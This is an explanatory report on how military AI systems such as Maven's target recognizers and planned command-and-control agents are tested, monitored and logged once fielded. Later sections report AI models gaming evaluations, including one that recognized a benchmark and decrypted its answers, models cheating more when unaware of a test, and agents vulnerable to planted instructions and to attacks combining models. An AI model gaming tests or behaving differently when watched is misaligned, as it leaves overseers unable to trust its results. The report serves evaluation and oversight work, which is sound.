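A confidence bound applies only to the conditions from which testers drew their trials. If the system is used in different conditions, even a perfect sample of the test conditions doesn't guarantee that the bound will hold.

A model that performs well on one terrain may do poorly on another. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused trouble, as did Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A soldier would still recognize such a tank, but it may look very little like the tanks in the training pictures.

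The position of the sensor can affect a system's accuracy as much as the scene does. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that looked for missiles. It did well under ideal conditions, but after the sensor's viewing angle changed, it was right only about 25 percent of the time, while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent. The test was useful because it exposed this weakness. It also shows that a model's confidence score may not fall when conditions become unfamiliar.

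An enemy can push accuracy below the test result by choosing the conditions. If the recognizer finds 95 percent of launchers in daylight and 30 percent at dusk, and a tenth of the launchers in the test moved at dusk, its average is 88.5 percent. If the enemy learns about the weakness and moves half of its launchers at dusk, the average falls to 62.5 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Camouflage has a similar effect. A Ukrainian drone developer told the Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because they were all camouflaged. When an enemy can exploit a weakness at will, accuracy in the worst condition is a better guide to performance than the average.

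A model that reads its inputs perfectly can still be wrong if the data is out of date. Satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) indicates that the school a US missile hit in Minab, Iran, in 2026 had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A test that feeds a targeting tool correct, current records can't show what the tool will recommend when a record is ten years out of date. Testers can add old and contradictory records to find out. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* suggests automatically comparing records with public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any mismatch. That would catch some errors if the public map is right.

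The gap between test results and performance in the field can widen over time. In an NPR interview, Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson mentions "algorithmic drift", the tendency of algorithms to become less accurate over time. The term is slightly misleading, because most fielded models don't change until someone retrains them, while the equipment, the season and the enemy's habits do. A bound calculated from last summer's tests may be correct for the conditions at the time but not for current ones.

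### Where Maven's 60 percent comes from

The most quoted accuracy figures for a military AI system are for Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Air Force Times adds that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

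These figures seem to come from a single Bloomberg article by Manson. She told Hendrix that she visited the corps in about 2023 and saw an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System before the article came out. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) carried the article's opening on February 29, 2024. So the measurements are nearly three years old at least, and probably older.

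Published accounts of these figures also differ. The Air Force Times attributes them to Pentagon data and applies the 60 percent to objects in general. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the 60 percent as the rate for identifying a tank in good weather, with 30 percent in snow. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, connects the figure below 30 percent with deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. These may be separate measurements, or one or two whose details got confused as articles repeated them.

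Maven's 60 percent could be recall, which would mean it missed four objects in ten, or precision, which would mean four in ten of its flags were wrong. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* doesn't specify which, and it gives no sample size. With 50 independent images, the margin of error around 60 percent would be about 14 percentage points either way; with 5,000, it would be less than 1.5. The gap between Maven and the analysts is large enough that it is probably real, but the retellings don't contain enough information to calculate a proper bound.

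Figures from Maven's first months are just as hard to compare. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the system identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, says that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were incorrect. The figures may come from different sites and use different measures, but they could also describe the same model. A model that found 80 of 100 real objects and also flagged 90 patches of scrub would have 80 percent recall, but more than half of its detections would be wrong.

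The newest figures, both from Manson's book, are the fall from 70 to 30 percent between Afghanistan and the Philippines and the ten wrong detections per square kilometer. Neither is an overall score for the current system. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image analysis, has disclosed more about speed. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Whitworth, who led the agency, said that latency had improved 80 percent in a year, but he gave no accuracy rate. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven as telling objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also accredited two models, one of them from Maven, under formal evaluation criteria. The agency therefore presumably has newer results, but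 no up-to-date overall figure seems to be public. The 60 percent figure dates from earlier in Maven's history and is poor evidence of how well or badly the models that US forces use now perform.

Even a good current figure would not show whether the tool makes strikes less harmful. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven's introduction reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The analysis, published jointly with Airwars, looks at early use in Somalia. A rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that Maven caused it, because the number of strikes and the rules for them can change in the same period. But it undercuts the argument that better detection must mean fewer civilian deaths, since an army that finds targets faster may also attack more of them.

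### Choosing which flights to make

Testers can narrow the gap between test and wartime conditions with a designed experiment, in which they plan which conditions to combine. The simplest alternative is to start from good conditions and change one at a time, but then testers don't see how the system performs when two bad conditions coincide.

For the recognizer, take three factors with two settings each: day or dusk, dry or green ground, and a bare or netted launcher. That makes eight combinations. If the team can afford only four, it could choose these:

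| Light | Ground | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Dry | Bare |
| Day | Green | Netted |
| Dusk | Dry | Netted |
| Dusk | Green | Bare |

The flights test the recognizer once on every pair of settings, including dusk with nets, dusk with green ground, and nets with green ground, using half the number of combinations. The team should fly the combinations in random order so that a change in the weather during the week isn't mistaken for the effect of a net.

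But the short plan never tests the recognizer on a netted launcher on green ground at dusk. If the recognizer fails only there, it will pass all four combinations. The plan also can't fully separate the effect of one factor from the joint effect of the other two, so a bad result over green ground might need more flights to explain. Real war has far more than three factors. Ten factors at two settings each give 1,024 combinations, not counting the conditions nobody thought to list.

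Broad coverage also leaves fewer trials for each condition. Three hundred independent flights without a failure give an overall upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. If those flights are split evenly among four combinations of conditions, each combination gets 75, and the bound for any one of them is about 4 percent. The overall figure can also mislead because the plan gives dusk as much weight as day. To predict performance for a brigade that mostly works in daylight, testers have to reweight the results to match its actual mix of conditions.

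A good plan should also reserve new images for retesting whichever model scores best. *Point, click, destroy* reports that in 2021–22 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine. If 1,500 models all had a true success rate of 60 percent and each were tested on 100 separate objects, the luckiest would score about 76 percent. Its score would drop back toward 60 percent on new images, and only a second test could reveal this before troops used the model.

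### How far to trust a simulator

Simulation makes it practical to test the missing combinations of conditions. The team can run the recognizer over simulated green ground at dusk ten thousand times. The results are useful only to the extent that the recognizer fails in simulation when it would fail in reality, so testers need to validate the simulator by comparing its results with those of live tests.

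The most convincing check is a prediction made in advance. The team freezes the simulator, uses it to predict what the recognizer will do on a set of planned flights, and then makes the flights. It should compare individual results as well as averages. The recognizer may find 90 percent of launchers both in simulation and in live flights, even though dust causes all the simulated misses and shadows cause the real ones. Testers would then spend months improving performance in dust without fixing the real misses.

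The number of live flights limits what this check can prove. If the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of 20 independent flights, the team can rule out a disagreement rate above about 14 percent. A simulator that might be wrong about one flight in seven cannot by itself establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many runs it completes. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty about what happens in the simulator, but they don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the world.

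Testers can still combine the two kinds of evidence. In research sponsored by DOT&E, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues developed Bayesian methods for combining results from contractors, developmental tests, live fire, simulation and operational tests (*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, 2023). A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible failure rates based on earlier evidence and revises it as new results arrive. Testers can give less weight to less trustworthy evidence.

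The weight a team gives simulated flights can affect the bound on the failure rate more than the flights themselves. Suppose the recognizer completes 300 independent live flights and 2,700 simulated ones without a failure. The live flights alone give a bound of about 1 percent. If the team counts each simulated flight as a full trial, it has 3,000 trials and a bound of 0.1 percent. If it counts each as a tenth of a trial, it has the equivalent of 570 trials and a bound of about 0.5 percent. Because the team can get all three figures from the same set of flights, an official who reads only the final figure needs to know which weight the team used and why. Validation can help justify a weight under conditions like those of the live flights. If no live flight has covered snow, the weight for simulated flights in snow is mostly a judgment about the simulator's physics.

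### Fielding in stages

The remaining differences between test and war show up only when the tool is in use, which is a reason to start small. An army can first run the tool in the background, where analysts compare its flags with their own but nobody acts on the tool's flags. Then one unit can use it in one region, with every flag checked, and other units can follow if the results stay good.

Maven's first deployments worked somewhat like this. Manson told NPR that the team ran its algorithms alongside real operations at forward centers before relying on them. Early on, the software labeled trees as people and a cloud as a school bus, and operators stopped using it. The Maven team then sent an experienced drone analyst to work with the operators and adjust the software. A laboratory score would not have shown how quickly operators give up on software when the screen flickers. But the trial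 also measured the effect of the analyst's help, so a later unit without such a person might do worse with the same software.

Staged use is also a poor way to find misses. If the recognizer flags a lorry, somebody can check it, but if the recognizer and the analysts both overlook a launcher, there is no record that it was there. The army may learn of it only when it fires, or never. Reviewers can estimate the number of misses by searching a random sample of unflagged footage, but if targets are rare, the sample will need to be large.

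The first stage of deployment is too short to show much about rare disasters. If a unit uses the tool on 200 independent occasions without harming a civilian, this shows, at best, that the rate of such harm is below 1.5 percent. If the army then sends the tool to fifty units that each use it as often, there will be 10,000 uses, and a rate just under that limit would mean that almost 150 of them harm civilians. The enemy will also have had time to study the tool by then.

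## Can AI agents and frequently updated models be tested in the same way?

AI agents and frequently updated models can only partly be tested in the same way as the launcher recognizer, which gives one answer per picture and stays the same until somebody retrains it. An AI agent works through a chain of steps, each depending on the last. It might query a database, decide from the answer that it needs a drone's camera, and draft a plan from what the camera shows. Testers call the whole chain a trajectory. If every step has a 99 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a 30-step trajectory is free of errors only about 74 percent of the time (0.99^30). Real errors aren't independent, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees and does afterwards, so testers can't work out the true figure by testing single steps.

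When the Department of War launched its AI agent project, Agent Network, in June 2026, it committed to "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It did not specify a test method, standard or date in the announcement. The agents are meant to help "from campaign planning through execution", according to Holland & Knight's summary of the January 2026 AI strategy. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) reported in August that the department had missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network. The office that leads the project became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but its existing programs continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

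Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing test methods can justify for agents in command and control. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists chosen through personal contacts. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They didn't test any agents, and classified programs may have solved problems that appear unsolved in public documents. But their argument relies mainly on features that make agents useful, such as memory and the freedom to choose sources, so developers can't easily solve the testing problem by removing them.

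### Eight assumptions

The review found eight assumptions, in four groups:

| Group | What established test methods assume |
|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can sort possible behavior into classes and try a sample from each |
| Specification | Testers know in advance what kinds of input the system will get |
| Specification | The tools and data sources connected to the system are fixed |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one steady process |
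| Stability | Old results hold until somebody declares a change |
| Stability | The goal stays the same from test design to the end of the task |
| Composition | Tests of the parts predict the behavior of the whole |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it |

An agent's outputs are hard to test by type because two outputs of the same type can carry very different risks. For example, an agent that proposes troop movements might suggest shifting a maintenance unit between two support areas, or removing the unit that is screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would label both "reassign one unit", test the harmless one, and count the dangerous one as covered. The agent's inputs are also hard to specify in advance. If it chooses which radars and aircraft to query, a change in the test weather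 also changes its sources, and the tester can't easily tell which change made the results worse. The agent may also read text in which an enemy has planted instructions. If an ally's software joins the network halfway through an operation, the approved list of connections is out of date that day.

A planning agent could give two headquarters staffs different plans from the same information, even if neither staff made a mistake. One good plan is therefore weak evidence that the planner is reliable, and testers have to measure how much its plans vary. They also need a way to judge changes of goal. An agent that reorders a division's priorities may have responded to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and the new list could be identical in both cases.

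Composition can cause failures that separate tests miss. For example, a planning agent might split its work among three subagents, one each for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each subagent returns a sound plan and would pass its own test, but the supply plan has the brigade at the river on Tuesday and the strike plan has it there on Thursday. Staff officers used to catch such clashes by talking to each other, but the agent has replaced that conversation. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. The attacker combined them deliberately to cause harm, so the figure doesn't carry over to a headquarters, but the experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

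Faster agents are harder to supervise. An agent that reassigns units all day produces the most recommendations when the fighting is heaviest and officers have the least time to read them. As with the recognizer's operators, a rising approval rate may only mean that officers have stopped checking the recommendations.

### Ten smaller claims

Public test methods can't support a claim as broad as "this agent is reliable for command and control", in the view of Richard and colleagues. They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might still support if the methods mature:

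| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The agent is acceptable for one stated role and setting | Tests spread across a written description of that role and setting |
| Testers can recognize a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | A record of every step, scored against rules or by experts |
| High-consequence actions meet set rules before they happen | Software that checks each action and blocks violations |
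| Testers can tell a real change in behavior from ordinary variation | Many repeated runs from the same starting memory |
| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays, and runs with individual memories altered |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on a wrong memory, in time | Links from each memory to its copies, summaries and resulting actions |
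| Evidence about single agents holds for the team, or testers have measured the difference | Tests of the whole team in several arrangements |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages |
| They can trace a team's failure to its origin | Faults planted at each handover |
| They can detect new behavior that only the team shows | Monitoring of how the agents coordinate, before and after fielding |

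The claim about blocking actions looks the strongest. A rule such as "send nothing to a firing unit without a named officer's approval" is precise, and a simple program can enforce it without understanding the agent's reasoning. But nobody can write "support the main attack" as a rule that precise, so this method covers only a few critical actions.

The claim about a stated role is based on how self-driving cars are tested. Their makers list the roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle, then test it across that list. The conditions of war are harder to list, and an enemy will look for ones that were left out.

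Scoring every step takes experts a long time, so developers often have another language model do it. Richard and colleagues collected studies that found weaknesses in these judges. In the first expert-annotated benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. In another study, changing an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positives by up to 90 percent. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes might exploit this. Model judges are useful for picking out trajectories that a person should examine, but a passing grade from one shouldn't be enough to certify an agent.

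Claims about teams of agents have the least support. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A tester who ran two of these designs once each could easily choose the worse one.

The paper barely assesses supervision. To find out whether officers can supervise an agent, researchers need experiments on people, which were outside the review. They also need a stable measure of the agent's performance to judge whether officers trust it too much. This gap matters a great deal for Agent Network because the Department of War's main assurance is that commanders stay in charge of every decision.

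### A month of memory

Imagine an agent that helps a brigade look for rocket launchers. Each day it reads drone reports, plans 20 search flights, and keeps notes for the next day. Testers give it 300 independent scenarios, each starting with an empty memory, and it plans the flights soundly every time. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate with an empty memory is below about 1 percent.

On the agent's third day in service, low cloud hides a northern valley, and the agent notes that the drones saw no launchers there. That night it condenses its notes and shortens this one to "northern valley clear". It then sends fewer flights to the valley, so it gets fewer reports that could correct the note. Flights there fall by a tenth each day, from three a day to about one a week by day 30. By then an enemy battery has moved in. The agent's notes have changed how it behaves, so the brigade is no longer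 using the system that the testers examined. But a rule that requires retesting after a declared change doesn't apply, because the model, the software and the version number are the same.

The brigade could wipe the agent's memory every night, but the agent would then lose the knowledge that makes it useful. A compromise is to put an expiry date on the test evidence. Suppose the testers also tried the agent with a week of simulated notes, and the official approves it for seven days of accumulated memory. After that, the brigade must clear the notes, return to human planning, or get a new test with a longer memory. The approval should also name the person responsible for making sure this happens. In the example, the agent would lose its bad note after the seventh day, when the valley was still getting about two flights a day. The expiry date limits the damage, but it doesn't reveal that anything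 went wrong. Days are also a crude measure of accumulated memory, since an agent may write ten notes in a quiet week and a thousand in a week of heavy fighting.

Behavioral monitoring looks for the change itself, but it works badly if the point of comparison moves. A monitor that compares each day with the day before and raises an alarm when the valley's share drops by a fifth would never go off here, because the share drops by only a tenth at a time. Richard and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of the agent, as the official approved it, as a fixed reference and periodically giving it a sample of the live agent's inputs.

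On day 30 the team runs both agents 20 times on the same reports, because each one's plans vary from run to run. The frozen copy sends at least one flight to the valley in 19 runs, and the live agent in 4. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. But the live agent might be right, since it has a month of experience that the copy lacks, and the launchers might really have gone. So the team removes the live agent's notes one at a time and reruns it. Without the note "northern valley clear", the agent sends a flight there in 18 of 20 runs. The team traces the note to the cloudy day, and an intelligence officer rejects it. The team must then find everything that relied on the note, including a convoy route that another agent has planned through the valley.

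The approval can state in advance which findings trigger revalidation. A gap this wide, for example, could suspend the agent's permission to plan flights until it has passed the 300 scenarios again with a month of notes loaded. Kapusta and colleagues also call for revalidation at set intervals or after particular events, and say that assurance must depend on it. Choosing the threshold is the hard part, and Richard and colleagues list it as a main unsolved problem. A monitor that tracks 50 behaviors, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per day, would raise a false alarm every other day on average, and officers would soon ignore it. Richard and colleagues also find that developers seldom record where each memory came from. Without that record, the team could not have traced the note to the cloudy day.

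### New versions every few months

Updates are declared changes, so they should at least trigger a retest, but their frequency makes this difficult. Kane and Chaudhry point out that developers update the most capable general-purpose models every few months, while a single Pentagon security authorization can take 12 to 18 months. By the time reviewers finish, the version they examined may be obsolete. The Pentagon also wants new models in use within 30 days of release, according to its January strategy.

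There is a good case for updating often. A new version can remove faults that testers and users have already found, while an army that stays on the old version still has those faults, and an enemy may know about them too. Suppose testers run an old and a new version of an agent on the same 1,000 scenarios. The old version fails 40. The new one passes 30 of those but fails 10 that the old one passed, so it fails 20 in all. If the two versions were equally good, a split as lopsided as 30 to 10 would happen only about one time in 450, so the new version is almost certainly better on average. If the agent handles 100 similar tasks a day, each four weeks of delay puts 2,800 tasks on the old version and leads to about 56 extra failures.

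The ten new failures are the reason not to install the new version at once. They might all involve messages from allied units, for example, and officers who have learned to watch for the old version's mistakes won't be looking for these. Testers should therefore examine the new failures one by one. If they do all involve allied messages, the army could keep the old version for those messages and use the new one for most other work until the developers fix the problem. Testers also need to try the new version with the memory it will inherit, because it may interpret the old version's notes differently.

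Kane and Chaudhry propose splitting approval into two checks. Security reviewers would give fast-changing models quick provisional accreditation and then monitor them continuously. Independent testers would separately check whether each new version does what its vendor claims, and compare its performance with that of human analysts. This seems sensible, since a model can be safe to run on a network but still be bad at finding targets. But it works only if the second check is also quick, and Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon doesn't have the staff for it. One way to reduce the work might be the change control plans that Richard and colleagues mention from civilian medical regulation, in which a regulator approves a limited range of future changes in advance. A military version might let developers add a map format without a full retest, but still require one if they replaced the model.

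### A test system for every model

In March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies, through a program called MYSTIC DEPOT, for tools that could make repeated testing cheaper. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) describes two requested tools. The first is a set of benchmarks, or standard tasks with scoring rules, for government work at every level of secrecy. The second is an evaluation harness, software that gives the tasks to any vendor's model, records what the model does, and scores the results. The harness should also take in new models automatically, simulate damaged networks, and attack the models with hostile prompts.

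The request addresses several gaps in the documented methods. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the harness should audit AI agents safely and compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together. That comparison could provide some of the missing evidence on supervision. The harness would also monitor models continuously, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

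Such a harness would suit model updates well, because testers could run the same 1,000 scenarios on each new version within days. They would miss the bad note about the valley unless somebody loaded the live agent's memory into the harness. Reusing the same tests lets companies tune their models to the benchmarks, so the government asked for "gaming resistance". The harness also needs protection against gaming by the models themselves.

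### Models that recognize a test

While working on a benchmark of hard web searches, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the benchmark and decrypted the answers. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the model's score on those questions no longer measured how well it could search. Military testing may well face the same problem, since Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command has used Claude through Maven. Military exercises could be especially easy to recognize because they use invented countries and tidy reports.

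The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53 percent instead of 57. The update apparently made the model more honest on this task but also made the test a poorer guide to what it does when nobody mentions a test. The experiment covered only one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

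In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance a lot, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. This may help explain the Fable result, since peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly can look worse than it is, so testers can't assume that every score is too high.

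The possible size of the error depends on how often a model suspects a test. In simulated robot control, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in half of all episodes, the test would report an unsafe rate of 31.5 percent when the real rate was 39 percent. But the models in the study voiced suspicion in only 6 percent of the episodes in which they controlled a robot step by step, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes.

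Counting the times a model mentions a test probably isn't enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. A simple statistical probe of each model's internal activity could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign that it had noticed. The probe's readings also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. (Test questions and ordinary chats differ in other ways too, so the probe may partly have picked up on style.)

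Anthropic uses internal readings of this kind on its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for earlier models. According to cheema, the report gives little indication of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. Military testers who buy access to a company's model may be unable to take such readings. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

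Testers can make their tests harder to recognize. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test cases to resemble real use, varying their format, and adding control cases. For a headquarters agent, this could mean using old message traffic with its typing errors and gaps left in. Testers can also run the same scenario with and without an announcement that it is a test, as peralice did, and treat any difference in behavior as a warning. Even a careful imitation may contain something that reveals that it is a test, so it helps to compare test results with the agent's decisions in real operations, as Hsu and Arnesen did with theirs. An army can do this only if it has recorded those decisions and someone has worked out which were right.

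## What must be recorded and reported once a system is in use?

To compare a system's decisions in the field with its test results, or to find out why it failed, an army has to save much more than the decisions themselves. In the case of the pipe lorry, suppose the dead driver's family reports the strike only ten weeks after an operator accepted the recognizer's flag. A review team would need these records:

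| Record | What reviewers can't work out without it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its settings and its data | Whether this was the system that testers examined |
| Original video, with time, place and camera angle | What the model does if they run it again on the same pictures |
| Every output, with its confidence score | Whether the model was nearly certain or barely over its threshold |
| The operator's screen, and how long each item stayed on it | Whether the operator had a fair chance to spot the error |
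| Flags accepted and rejected, with any reasons | Whether operators were really checking |
| The order, who gave it, and what else they relied on | Whether the flag influenced the strike |
| The observed effect, including later reports from the ground | Whether the flag was right, and who was hurt |

A log of clicks might show that the operator accepted the flag at 9:14, but not that the picture had been on the screen for four seconds or that six more flags were waiting behind it. Even the time on screen is only an upper limit on how long the operator looked. Settings also need to be recorded, because if the unit had lowered the confidence threshold that week to catch more launchers, the tool would behave differently under the same approved version number.

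The team also needs records from ordinary days for comparison, and an army won't have them if it saves records only after a complaint. If every operator in the brigade takes four seconds, the problem is probably the workload rather than one operator's carelessness.

For an AI agent, the record must include its memory at the start of the task, every query it made and every reply it got. Rerunning the agent later is a poor substitute, because it may write a different plan and the databases it queried will have changed.

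### How records get lost

Video takes up most of the space. At 5 megabits a second, an hour of video fills 2.25 gigabytes, so fifty drones that each fly 20 hours a day produce about 68 terabytes a month. A large headquarters can store that, but a unit in the field with a few disks will probably overwrite its oldest footage. If it does so after 30 days, the video of the lorry will have been gone for almost six weeks when the family's report arrives.

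The unit could keep only a minute of video around each flag. This would save most of the storage space, but it would also delete footage of any launchers the recognizer missed, so the unit should keep a random sample of the remaining video as well. If anyone reports harm, the unit should stop deleting records from that day.

Each missing record limits a review in a different way. If reviewers have the model's flag and the operator's click but no video, they can't tell whether the model was bad or the lens was dirty. If they have the video but not the model version, they may test a newer model that no longer makes the mistake. If nobody recorded the screen, they have to rely on the operator's memory of one flag among hundreds.

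Classification can keep reviewers from seeing a whole record even when all of it has been kept. Say a system flagged a lorry in secret drone video, and the second source that confirmed the flag was an intercepted phone call held under tighter restrictions. Reviewers cleared only for the video will learn that a second source agreed, but not whether the callers were talking about the same lorry. At least one reviewer needs access to both records, which need a shared event number and timestamps from matching clocks. If the clocks are 30 seconds apart, reviewers may be unable to tell whether a warning appeared before or after the order.

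Contractors may hold some of the evidence. If a headquarters uses a model that runs on a contractor's servers, the contractor may delete the logs on its own schedule or retire the model version. The contract should specify what the contractor must save, for how long, and how quickly it must hand over the records. A contractor whose product may be at fault shouldn't be the only holder of the evidence. The army can also store a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code calculated from the file, to detect any later change.

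### Monitoring without an answer key

Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible AI (RAI) toolkit, is a checklist for project teams. Once a system is in use, teams should monitor it for drift, changes in its surroundings, misuse, unplanned uses, and operators losing their skills. They should also have a procedure for switching the system off or going back to an earlier version. The checklist leaves the choice of methods to the teams. The main difficulty is that in war, nobody may ever find out whether the system was right to flag something.

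Teams can monitor inputs without knowing any right answers. One common measure, which comes from credit scoring, is the population stability index. The team sorts the test footage and the new footage into the same categories. If e is a category's share of the test footage and a is its share of the new footage, the index is the sum over all categories of:

(a − e) × ln(a / e)

The index is zero when the mix hasn't changed. Suppose 80 percent of the test footage was in full daylight, 15 percent under cloud and 5 percent at dusk, and last week's shares were 50, 20 and 30 percent. The three terms come to about 0.14, 0.01 and 0.45, so the index is 0.60. Lenders conventionally treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

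That convention has no fixed connection to accuracy. A shift toward dusk makes this recognizer less accurate, but an equally large shift from green lorries to brown ones might do no harm. The index also misses any change that its categories don't capture, such as the arrival of plywood decoys, which don't alter the light. The right answer can also change while the image stays the same, as when a barracks becomes a clinic but keeps the same roof.

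The system's outputs are also ambiguous. With 10 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the recognizer raises about 83 flags. A rise to 160 flags would be equally consistent with an increase to about 100 launchers on the road or a doubling of the recognizer's false-alarm rate.

To tell them apart, the team needs to know whether some of the system's flags were correct, and the easiest flags to check are unrepresentative. Suppose the recognizer raises 100 flags and operators accept 60. Follow-up shows that 54 of those 60, or 90 percent, were right, but nobody checks the 40 rejected flags. Precision across all 100 could then be anywhere from 54 percent, if every rejected flag was wrong, to 94 percent, if every one was right. Sending a drone back to check a random ten of the rejected flags would narrow that range considerably.

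Another method is to plant cases with known answers. Each week the army could drive ten of its own launchers past the drones without telling the operators. If the recognizer usually finds nine and one week finds four, the drop is very unlikely to be bad luck. The army could also add wrong flags to the operators' queue, as testers do before fielding, to see whether operators still catch them. Someone who isn't working the queue must be able to block any strike on a planted case. These checks aren't perfect, since an army's own launchers may not look much like the enemy's.

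Sometimes the army learns whether one of the system's flags was correct only months later, when troops reach the place or prisoners talk. It can use that information only if it still has the original flags to compare it with.

### Which events should trigger a report?

Logs and monitors produce far more data than anyone can read, so an army has to decide which events people must report. These should include harm to civilians or friendly troops, and credible claims of such harm from outside the military. They should also include malfunctions, use outside the approved limits and sharp drops in a monitored measure. The loss of logs should be reported too, because it can hide any of these other events.

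There is a strong case for requiring reports of near misses as well as actual harm. Suppose the recognizer has a fault that makes it flag pipe lorries, and analysts catch 19 of every 20 such flags before anyone fires. If the army requires reports only of actual harm, it first learns of the fault when somebody dies. If it also asks for near misses, and analysts report only one in four, the chance that a report arrives before the first death is still about 83 percent, assuming the events are independent.

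Unexplained overrides are harder to handle. An operator who rejects a flag that the model scored at 98 percent may have seen the pipes, may distrust the tool, or may have pressed the wrong button. One such override means little, but thirty in a week from the same valley probably mean that something has changed there.

But a brigade that gets 2,000 flags a month and rejects 500 of them can't write a report on each rejection. At an hour per report, that would take about three people working full time for a single tool. The requirement would also give operators a reason to accept doubtful flags, because accepting one would need no paperwork. A narrow trigger avoids this burden, but the reports come late, and units have a motive to argue that an event doesn't count.

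A sensible compromise is to have the software log and count every override. Operators would explain only 20 a month, chosen at random, plus any made when the model's confidence was above 95 percent. A person would write a full report on every near miss and every case of harm.

### The proposed Pentagon program

In May 2026 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives proposed a reporting program for the whole Pentagon as part of the annual defense policy bill. It is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The program would cover AI systems in development, testing, procurement, fielding and operation. A "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

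- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- materially degrades performance or reliability, in real use or in realistic conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have led to significant unintended harm

The program would also cover vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could affect a mission, compromise a system, create a safety risk or cause unintended behavior, even if they have not yet done so.

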